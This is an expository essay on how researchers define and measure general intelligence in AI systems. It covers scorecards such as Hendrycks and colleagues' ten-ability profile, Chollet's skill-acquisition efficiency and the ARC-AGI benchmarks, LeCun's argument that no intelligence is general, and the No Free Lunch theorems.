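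The word "most" can produce odd ratings. If a list has 100 tasks and "most" means more than half, a system that matches the median skilled adult on 51 tasks and fails the other 49 completely could count as competent, provided it can learn. A system that outperforms every human on 49 tasks and is no better than an unskilled person on the other 51 would count only as emerging.

The comparison group is also demanding because, from level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English, for example, only with that of fluent, literate adults. Someone who speaks one language, plays no instrument and cannot program would fall below the median of skilled adults in translation, music and programming. With enough such tasks on the list, an ordinary person would not be rated a competent general intelligence.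 The grid can't settle such cases because Morris and colleagues say an unambiguous rating requires a standard set of tasks, which they did not supply.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, replace the two columns with five degrees of generality above zero, and count domains where Morris and colleagues count tasks:

- G.1 is mastery of a single task. They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, here.
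- G.2 is mastery of a set of closely related tasks. A self-driving Waymo car qualifies because driving includes navigation, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules.
- G.3 is success in several domains that need different mental abilities, such as language, logic and creative work. ChatGPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both examples.
- G.4 is success in the majority of human cognitive domains.
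- G.5 is success in all of them.

The degrees distinguish a Go program from a self-driving car, though both would be called "narrow". They are less useful for comparing chatbots. G.3 covers systems that work in anywhere from a few domains to almost half of them, so ChatGPT-3.5 has the same degree as a later model that could also operate a computer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel record that difference on their other scales, such as autonomy and the complexity of an agent's goals. They want to help governments decide which systems need rules for a single industry and which could cause problems in many industries at once, and a coarse scale may be enough for that.

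### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* has the most detailed scorecard. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They base the list of required abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which classifies human mental abilities. Psychologists derived it from a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

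*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that one standard version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and built ten categories from the rest, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
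| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The points come from many small tests, most of them modelled on tests for people. GPT-5 scored zero on one reasoning test, a card-sorting game in which the player must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". It got full marks for transcribing speech but none for judging rhythm or music. Both models scored zero on memory storage, for which an examiner might mention a grocery list or show the system a film, then ask about it days later.

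Retrieval has two parts, fluency in producing ideas and accuracy about facts. GPT-5 got 4 of the 6 points for fluency, but it got none of the 4 for accuracy because it often made things up. To test accuracy, a tester might ask about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored the same on speed. Both could read, write and do simple arithmetic quickly, but GPT-5 was slow with images and sound, and GPT-4 couldn't handle them.

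Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 these scores in October 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores. People grade the scorecard's tasks by hand, so two careful graders could reach different totals.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that some strengths can hide weaknesses. A model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work each time it starts, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. They call these workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task builds up weeks of material. Whether such a substitute counts as an ability was also a question about tools on the operations account. A user may find a good notebook an adequate substitute for memory, but Hendrycks and colleagues are testing for the abilities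 that people have, so they regard the notebook as a way of avoiding the test.

### What an average can hide

Adding up ten equally weighted scores lets strength in one ability make up for any weakness in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage. Its speed alone would earn 9 points towards general intelligence, though it couldn't retain anything new from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a more extreme system, with full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory storage. It would have a form of amnesia but still score 90%, the same as a system with 90% in all ten.

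The total also depends on the weight of the missing ability. GPT-5 averages about 63% on the nine abilities other than memory storage. If *w* is the share of the total given to storage, and the other nine divide the rest equally, its score is 63 × (1 − *w*):

- With no weight on storage, it scores 63%.
- With the actual weight of 10%, it scores 57%.
- With a weight of 20%, it scores 51%.
- With a weight of 50%, it scores 32%.

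The total score also depends on how the abilities are divided. The list of sixteen counts long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues count them as two. Merging them would leave nine equally weighted abilities and raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory of human abilities but proposes a very different scale. Half of the score is the average of four cognitive domains, and the other half is sensory and motor skill. A chatbot with no body and perfect marks in the four cognitive domains would score 50%, compared with 80% if all five domains counted equally. The argument for the heavier weight is that human thinking depends so much on having a body. Someone who wants to know what desk work a system could do has little reason to use this weighting.

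Another option is to change the average. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an arithmetic mean and proposes measuring how well balanced the profile is. The simplest alternative is a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. This stops high scores from hiding a zero, but it gives zeros far too much weight. A single zero makes the whole result zero, so GPT-5 would get 0%. If its memory storage score rose from 0% to just 1%, the result would jump to about 39%, even though its abilities would have barely changed.

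Hendrycks and colleagues compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. That comparison fits their total score poorly, because adding scores lets strong abilities compensate for weak ones. They acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. The profile is much more informative because it shows that GPT-5 had caught up with educated adults in reading and mathematics but not in memory, which can't be inferred from its total of 57%.

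Whether a zero should rule out general intelligence depends on the account of intelligence. After some brain injuries, people can no longer form lasting memories but still reason and converse, and most of us would still call them generally intelligent. They had learned a great deal before the injury, as a language model has before its release. The missing memory is a much more serious defect on accounts that require a system to learn, such as Shanahan's, or that measure how efficiently it acquires skills.

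### The argument that general machines already exist

Four academics, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, wrote in *Nature* in February 2026 that machines with general intelligence already exist. They hold that general intelligence requires breadth with sufficient depth, and that current systems have both. These requirements exclude a pocket calculator, which is too narrow, and a program with one stock reply for every subject, which would be too shallow.

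Much depends on what level of performance counts as sufficient. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar case in 2023, and Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, does not yet perform well enough. Chen and his colleagues have a stronger case three years later because the models are much better. They are also right to resist a standard that people would fail. No human is an expert in every field, and many well-educated adults could not get a full score on the scorecard of Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires mastery of everything from calculus to musical rhythm.

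A reply published on Marcus's website in 2026 objects that success on benchmarks does not entail generality. A benchmark contains a limited number of tasks, and its designers usually choose ones that are easy to score. Developers may also have trained a model on very similar questions. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, make the same complaint about AI companies and advise examiners to rephrase questions or write new ones. They treat a high score on a dataset as a necessary but usually not sufficient condition for having the ability it tests.

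The reply is logically correct, but it proves less than it may seem to. No finite set of results entails that a person is generally intelligent either, yet employers still learn something from exams. How strongly the results support the claim depends on how the evaluators chose the tasks. If a system passes 95 out of 100 tasks drawn at random from everything it is supposed to be able to do, its true pass rate is very probably between about 89% and 98%. The same score on 100 exam questions is little evidence of whether the system can run a project or comfort a grieving customer.

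The *Nature* argument succeeds for a modest standard of generality. Current models perform a very wide range of text tasks at least as well as an ordinary adult, and new, privately written questions can rule out memorised answers. The argument is much weaker for a standard that requires human-level performance in every broad ability. GPT-5's zero for memory storage and poor scores in vision counted against it on that standard in 2025, and better results in mathematics or programming would not make up for those weaknesses. Claiming that a newer model meets the stricter standard would require testing those abilities directly.

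### Dropping "intelligence" and measuring breadth

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that researchers stop trying to measure intelligence and measure generality across tasks instead. They define the generality of a model M as

E(M) = the expected value of f(t), for tasks t drawn from Q.

Here f(t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution that gives how often each task comes up. This is a weighted average, like universal intelligence and the ten-part scorecard, but the user chooses the weights. Suppose a model scores 0.9 at summarising, 0.8 at translating and 0.2 at programming. For an office whose work is 60% summaries, 30% translation and 10% programming, the model's generality is 0.80. For a software company whose work is 10% summaries, 10% translation and 80% programming, it is 0.33.

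Stating the mixture of work makes the choice of weights visible, though it may also seem to make generality a matter of taste. When a score relies on a reference machine or a set of equal weights, a reader could easily miss how much that choice affects the result. A score based on a stated mixture measures how useful a model is across that work, and two people can compare models only if they agree on the mixture.

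Dhar and colleagues reject two assumptions that often accompany the idea of intelligence. *Stability* is the assumption that one fixed set of tasks will always be the right test. *Realism* is the assumption that good scores come from a single underlying property, similar to the general factor in psychology. To show that generality needs neither, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first optimises for all three sports. The second assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third tries to give the robot a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the three sports make incompatible demands.

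The story shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a general athletic ability. It is not a convincing argument that this approach works better, because only the first engineer knew that polo was on the list. If the demands of the three sports are incompatible, the first robot should have trouble with them too.

They also offer data showing that models that do better on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, earlier benchmarks in the same series as ARC-AGI-3, don't necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is a reason not to choose a chatbot by its score on abstract puzzles, but it is weak evidence that intelligence is the wrong concept, because people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout.

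Their mathematical argument for testing many tasks is more useful. When tasks come from the same distribution, the likely gap between a model's measured and true performance shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so going from one task to 100 makes it about ten times smaller. The guarantee applies only to tasks from that distribution, so benchmark results can't establish how well a model performs on tasks outside it.

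Dhar and colleagues then argue that an average is not enough, because a model that fails only trivial tasks could have the same average as one that fails only the hardest. This is true, and it counts against their own definition, which is an average. They suggest also plotting success against difficulty and measuring how widely the successes are spread along the difficulty scale. They consider a model with less spread more general.

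Their formula for the spread can give a more capable model a lower generality score. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 10. The second can do everything the first can and much more, but the formula makes it about 32 times less general because its successes cover a longer stretch of the difficulty scale.

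## Generality as the ability to learn new tasks efficiently

A test of many tasks measures what a system can do when it is tested. If generality is the ability to learn efficiently, this matters less than how readily the system learns things it was not prepared for. Suppose two clerks each process forty insurance claims an hour, but one has had the job for ten years and the other started on Monday. They are equally skilled, but if the firm began selling a kind of insurance new to both, most managers would give the new work to the second clerk.

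### How developers can buy skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the fullest case for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argues that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls *priors*, or by giving the machine more *experience*, usually training data.

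An engineer could use priors to produce skill by working out the answer to an IQ test question and writing a program that outputs it. The program would get the question right, but the engineer would have done all the thinking. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes a proof. To produce skill from experience, the engineer could fill a table with situations from a video game and the best move in each. In a new situation, the program would look up the most similar entry. With enough entries, it could master any game that supplies unlimited training data by lookup alone.

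OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence in a person than in a machine. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a strong player must have learned, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. Deep Blue's programmers gave it much of its chess knowledge, so its victory over Kasparov was mostly evidence of the programmers' intelligence.

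Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when the user only wants a particular task done. A hospital that needs a program to read one kind of X-ray has little reason to care whether the program learned from a thousand images or a million. Efficient learning matters more when examples are scarce or situations are too varied to cover in advance. Chollet cites research in which 30 million training situations were not enough for a model to learn to drive.

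### From local to extreme generalisation

*Generalisation* is the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes four levels:

- **None.** Nothing about the task is uncertain. A noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game is at this level.
- **Local.** The system handles new examples of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen.
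- **Broad.** It copes with unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would qualify.
- **Extreme.** It handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract similarities to anything it has met before.

Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks people encounter. In 2019 he thought only living things had reached the extreme level, and he placed the neural networks of the time at the local level. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have released much stronger models since then.

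A situation can be new to a system without being new to its developers. A chess program may never have been run on a certain opening, but its programmer may have written a reply to that opening in advance. Chollet therefore wants tests whose tasks are unfamiliar to both the system and its developers. He also thinks adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't help much, because developers who know the tasks beforehand can prepare the system for fifty as well as for one.

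### The definition as a formula

Chollet's definition of intelligence uses four terms. *Scope* is the set of tasks on which someone wants to judge the system. *Priors* are the information about a task's solution that the system had at the start. *Experience* is the new, relevant information it received while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is how far the solution goes beyond what the training examples show.

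For a system that reaches a required level of skill, the core of the formula is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The full formula averages this over different ways of teaching the task and over all the tasks in scope, giving more weight to tasks that people value more. If the test only repeats the training examples, the generalisation difficulty is zero, so even a perfect performance scores zero.

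Suppose three systems learn an unfamiliar card game until each wins 80% of its matches. The numbers in the table are invented and use a scale where 1 is the amount of information in a complete solution to the game.

| System | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which played a few dozen games | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B, which played many thousands | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
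| C, whose programmers wrote in a strategy | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A and B have the same skill and the same priors, but A scores five times as high because it needed a sixth of the experience. B received the equivalent of more than two complete solutions before it could play well. Its true score would be even lower than the table shows, because fewer of the test positions would be new to it after thousands of games. C needed the least practice, but it scores half as high as A because its programmers had built in most of its skill.

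Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate the complexity of an environment in Legg and Hutter's measure. Someone also has to choose the scope, and Chollet says the value of one scope over another is "entirely subjective". The formula is more useful as advice for designing tests. An examiner should choose tasks that need little prior knowledge, limit practice and keep the tasks secret.

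### Memorised routes and an internalised map

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the same idea more briefly on their website, If Anyone Builds It. They advise assessing how general something is by asking "how much it learns" rather than how much it knows. People are not born able to build skyscrapers or moon rockets, and our distant ancestors never had to, so these abilities must come from a capacity to learn about unfamiliar things.

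Their example is two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from her house to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office. Beth studies a map until she knows the town's layout. Alice may be faster on her memorised routes, and Beth needs more time to plan hers. But Beth can drive to places she has never been, avoid traffic at rush hour and perhaps even help design the streets of another town.

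Alice might score higher than Beth on a driving test that used only Alice's three routes. Beth's advantage would appear only if the examiner chose a new destination. A town with 20 places has 20 × 19 = 380 one-way trips between them, and a single map covers them all. Learning something reusable, like a map, helps explain why some learners need less experience than others.

### Learning with too little time and memory

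The AI researcher Pei Wang adds another requirement by defining intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted in Xu, 2024, *What is Meant by AGI?*). The resources are mainly computing time and memory. A real system has limited amounts of both, so it must select which possibilities to try and what information to keep. With unlimited time and memory, it could try everything and never need to forget anything.

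Xu proposes a milder version, which requires only that the resources be limited. For *general* intelligence he also requires an open environment, one that may change in ways the system's past experience did not prepare it for. He argues that a system that can adapt to such an environment can learn a wide range of tasks.

Chollet's main formula counts information and leaves out computing time, which he treats separately. A machine that watched one game of chess, calculated for a thousand years and then played brilliantly would score very well on the formula but look much less intelligent on Wang's definition. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the goal Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, also depends on how fast a system adapts.

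### How the ARC tests work

Chollet designed a set of puzzles in 2019 to put his definition into practice. It is now called ARC-AGI-1 and is the first in a series run by ARC Prize, a nonprofit he co-founded. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule, such as filling in every closed shape, turns one grid into the other in each pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

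The design follows the formula closely. The puzzles use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so people and machines should start with similar priors. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which keeps experience low. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, and ARC Prize keeps some puzzles hidden so that developers cannot prepare for them. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

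ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public attempted each one, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. ARC Prize reported that 1,455 teams entered its 2025 competition and that the best scored 24% on the hidden set, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. It had also scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which no longer distinguished between the leading models.

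ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no worked examples or instructions, and has to try actions, see what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. This means the player has to collect the evidence, all of which the older versions provided at the start.

The scoring also changed. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is

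(human actions ÷ AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model gets 25% for the level. If it needs 200, it gets 1%. Actions in the game are a rough measure of experience, so this comes close to measuring skill-acquisition efficiency directly. Thinking between actions is free.

People can solve all the games, but most take more actions than the baseline, so an ordinary person scores below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

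### From half a percent to nearly everything

At the March release, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, 0.37%. After ARC Prize revised the results in April, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, 0.50%. Six months after the release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026, rescored in April) | 0.50% | no score |
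| GPT-5.6 Sol (by July) | 7.8% | no score |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the Standard harness can write notes to itself and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer designed for its model. For Astra, these features keep the reasoning between requests and summarise long histories, which is called *compaction*. The Standard harness therefore allows comparison between companies, while the Provider Adapter harness is closer to how customers use the model.

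The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, far above its best score in the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning but only 17.5% with a little, which is hard to explain if the score depends mainly on how well a model reasons. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although those results came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% in the same harness, which is still a very large gain in a short time.

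In the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that it learns this kind of game from less experience than most people do. However, the median is an easier standard than the original baseline, which The Decoder described as the second-best of ten first-time players.

Astra's advantage disappears if efficiency is measured in money. The adapter run cost about $18,800. Because 25 of the 135 games are public, the hidden set has at most 110, so the run cost at least $170 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. That difference matters to anyone who shares Wang's concern with limited resources, although computing costs may fall.

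ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It calls Astra's result "meaningful progress" but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A person who starts a business or looks after a sick relative has none of these advantages. When ARC Prize released the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the result.

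OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. According to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), it was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize confirmed the result. The article does not specify which harness was used. With the adapter, the gain over September would be only a tenth of a percentage point, but 100% in the Standard harness would be a major advance. The model's score on one index of programming ability did not improve, and users complained that it got stuck repeating steps in long tasks. These are reasons to doubt that a perfect score on short games predicts how well a model will handle long projects.

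### Practice on the format

These scores are open to an objection based on Chollet's own argument. If developers can give a system skill at chess through practice, they can presumably give it skill at unfamiliar games by training it on thousands of similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic could have trained the model to explore, plan and correct mistakes in games of this type without seeing the hidden ones.

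Some evidence for this suspicion comes from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his results cannot show what data Anthropic used.

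ARC Prize uses hidden games and new versions to address this problem. Hidden games prevent a developer from hard-coding the answers. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet would rule out such a harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts only general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test.

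However, keeping the test games hidden does not stop a developer from preparing a system for games of that kind. Chollet himself made this point in 2019 about benchmarks that tested programs on new levels of a familiar video game. He counted success on them as local generalisation, because the new levels came from the same source as the old ones. The games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from one another much more than the levels of one game do, but they still share a format.

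New versions are a better defence. The commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both of the older ARC tests but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. If its earlier scores had reflected an ability to learn any new task, it should have done much better. Part of the drop comes from the stricter scoring and the harness, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had only learned to solve grid puzzles. But the results suggest that a new format is most informative before developers have had time to train for it, a period that lasted a few months for ARC-AGI-3.

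A high score after practice on the format is still good evidence that a system can learn new tasks of that kind, though it is weaker evidence about other kinds. People who have played many video games also pick up new ones faster, and we would still say that they learn them.

### Learning within a prompt

A language model stores what it learned in training in its *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights usually stay the same while people use the model. Anything it picks up during a game of ARC-AGI-3 exists only in the text and reasoning that the harness keeps for it. If this doesn't count as learning, the ARC scores have little to do with the learning account.

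Xu argues that typical machine-learning systems show intelligence during training but none afterwards. But his definition of adaptation seems to cover learning within a prompt. The definition requires that a system's performance tends to improve and that its internal state changes in a certain direction. Both happen when a model works out the rules of a game, if we count the stored text as part of the system.

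An experiment by OpenAI shows how much a model can depend on that text. The official harness of the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game became too long. The model had a list of its remaining moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that when they kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both tests, so the difference came from how much information about the earlier game was available to the model.

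ARC Prize saw similar behaviour when it gave Astra a place to write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added the rules for combat, built a model of the guards' patrols and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so this run is weak evidence of whether Astra learns better than people, but it is hard to deny that Astra was learning the game.

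The model has no way to keep the skill. Suppose a game takes 300 actions to finish the first time and 100 once the player knows the rules. Someone who plays it on ten separate days and remembers the rules needs 300 + 9 × 100 = 1,200 actions. A model that starts from nothing each day needs 3,000. Saved notes could reduce the difference, but they work poorly for skills that are hard to put into words.

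Learning within a prompt is real learning, but in its present form it suits short tasks better than long ones. ARC-AGI-3 cannot measure how well a system learns over longer periods, because everything a player needs to learn fits into a single game. A test of longer learning would have to give a system new tasks weeks later that build on the earlier ones, and measure how much it had to relearn.

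## The case that no intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to the people who have it. He therefore thinks most accounts of general intelligence are mistaken to take people as the example and ask how close machines come. On a podcast in December 2025 he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He and three co-authors made the case at length two months later, in the paper that proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence.

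### Specialists who overlook their limits

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with evolution, which made people very good at walking, handling objects and making sense of what they see, because their ancestors needed these skills to survive in the physical world. People are hopeless at a vast number of other tasks, but rarely notice because they seldom have to do them. When they try to say what "general" means, they reason in a circle, listing the things people can do and concluding that people are general.

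Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen as a counterexample to the claim that a person can specialise in anything, including medicine, plumbing and chess. Many consider Carlsen the greatest chess player of all time, so his play shows roughly how far human learning can go at chess. A modern program beats him easily, and writing such a program is not particularly difficult. LeCun says in an interview that a $30 gadget is enough to beat most people (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). The main obstacle for people is memory. If each position allows about 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards.

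They also appeal to *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that computers struggle with many things people find easy, such as walking, but do well at many things people find hard, such as chess. LeCun's examples include logarithm tables, which mathematicians once spent their careers filling in, and symbolic integrals, which science-fiction writers used to test a robot's intelligence. Computers have done both for decades, yet robots still can't match a cat. The usual explanation is that evolution has made walking and seeing feel effortless, which hides how much computation they take.

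The paradox is good evidence that people misjudge which tasks are hard. Carlsen's defeats are weaker evidence that people are not general, because they concern ability at only one task. A decathlete would lose to a specialist in each of the ten events and still be the best all-round athlete. The computer is not an objective standard either, because chess has not been solved and nobody knows how far the best programs fall short of perfect play.

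### Three tests for a definition

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition of the field's goal must pass three tests, and that every popular definition of AGI fails at least one.

| Test | What it requires | A definition that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Someone could in theory build the system | Legg and Hutter's, because no finite system could do well in every environment a computer can describe |
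| Consistent | Whatever it calls general really is general | Hassabis's, because it covers only what humans can do and seems to leave out physical tasks |
| Assessable | Researchers can measure progress towards it | OpenAI's, because it would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks |

Chollet's definition also fails for inconsistency, since he wrote that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

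No definition of general intelligence could pass both of the first two tests as the paper applies them, because the paper takes "general" to mean "covering everything". A definition that covers every possible task is not feasible, and one that covers fewer is not consistent. Ordinary usage is much less strict. For example, a general store doesn't sell everything, and a general practitioner sends some patients to a surgeon.

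Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are arguing about semantics. They reply that the wording matters when it sets the goal of a whole field, because people who believe humans are general end up trying to imitate them, which they consider too modest an aim. The warning is fair, but a researcher can aim well beyond human abilities and still use "general" in its ordinary sense.

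They propose replacing it with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which avoids the word "general" and is judged by how quickly a system can learn to outperform people at human tasks and to do useful tasks that people cannot do. They expect such a system to need several specialised models, and they would not want the same AI to predict protein structures and fold laundry.

The substitute doesn't fully pass their own tests. They leave "useful" undefined, noting that others have proposed defining it by economic value or agreement in society, so an examiner wouldn't know which non-human tasks to time. On human tasks, their standard is higher than the definitions they reject. A system that met it could do everything Hassabis asks of AGI once it had learned the tasks, so the disagreement is partly about the name.

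### A theorem about a late bus

LeCun also argued mathematically, telling James Manyika, a Google executive, that there can never be a completely general intelligence, for the same reason that the *No Free Lunch* theorems limit what any learning system can learn efficiently. In 1996, David Wolpert published a well-known version of these theorems about learning from examples.

Suppose a learner knows whether a bus was late on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict whether it will be late on Wednesday. Three days with two possible outcomes each give eight possible records. One learner predicts that Wednesday will be the same as Tuesday, and another predicts the opposite.

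| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | "Same as Tuesday" | "Opposite of Tuesday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | late | late | right | wrong |
| late | late | on time | wrong | right |
| late | on time | late | wrong | right |
| late | on time | on time | right | wrong |
| on time | late | late | right | wrong |
| on time | late | on time | wrong | right |
| on time | on time | late | wrong | right |
| on time | on time | on time | right | wrong |

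Each learner is right in four of the eight cases, and no other rule does better. Whatever happened on Monday and Tuesday, two records fit, one with a late bus on Wednesday and one without, so any prediction is right for only one of them. Every learner is therefore right half the time if all eight records count equally.

More data would not help. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a short proof that if there are *k* possible labels and every labelling is equally likely, every learner's expected error rate on unseen cases is

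(*k* − 1) / *k*.

If every possible labeling is equally likely, a learner's expected error rate on unseen examples is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten, however many examples it has seen. The assumption is odd because it implies that a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Counting every labelling equally means assuming that the past doesn't help predict the future. With real buses it does help, because a road closure or a bad timetable tends to cause delays several days running. Suppose that the two records in which all three days are the same each have a probability of 35%, and the other six have 5% each. "Same as Tuesday" is now right 35 + 35 + 5 + 5 = 80% of the time, and "opposite of Tuesday" only 20%.

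Unequal probabilities help only if the days already seen carry information about the next one. If the bus were usually late on Mondays but a coin toss decided Wednesdays, every rule for predicting Wednesdays would again be right half the time. So the theorem's relevance to intelligence depends on whether the problems people and machines face have patterns that a learner can use, and whether those patterns are similar enough across problems for one learner to use them all.

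Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real datasets tend to have patterns. A list of labels with a pattern has a short description, but a random list almost never does. Fewer than one in 500 random strings of yes-or-no labels can be shortened by ten bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues found that they could greatly compress the labels in most of the real datasets they tried.

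They then arranged the entries from tables of data, including records of airline delays, like the pixels of an image and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. The columns of these tables have no spatial arrangement for such networks to use, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new data, and the team proved limits on their error rates. They attribute this to the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns and the world's data tends to contain them.

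This is good evidence that one kind of learner can be useful in unrelated fields, but it doesn't show that the learner would match a specialist in each. The datasets may also make the world look more orderly than it is, because people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

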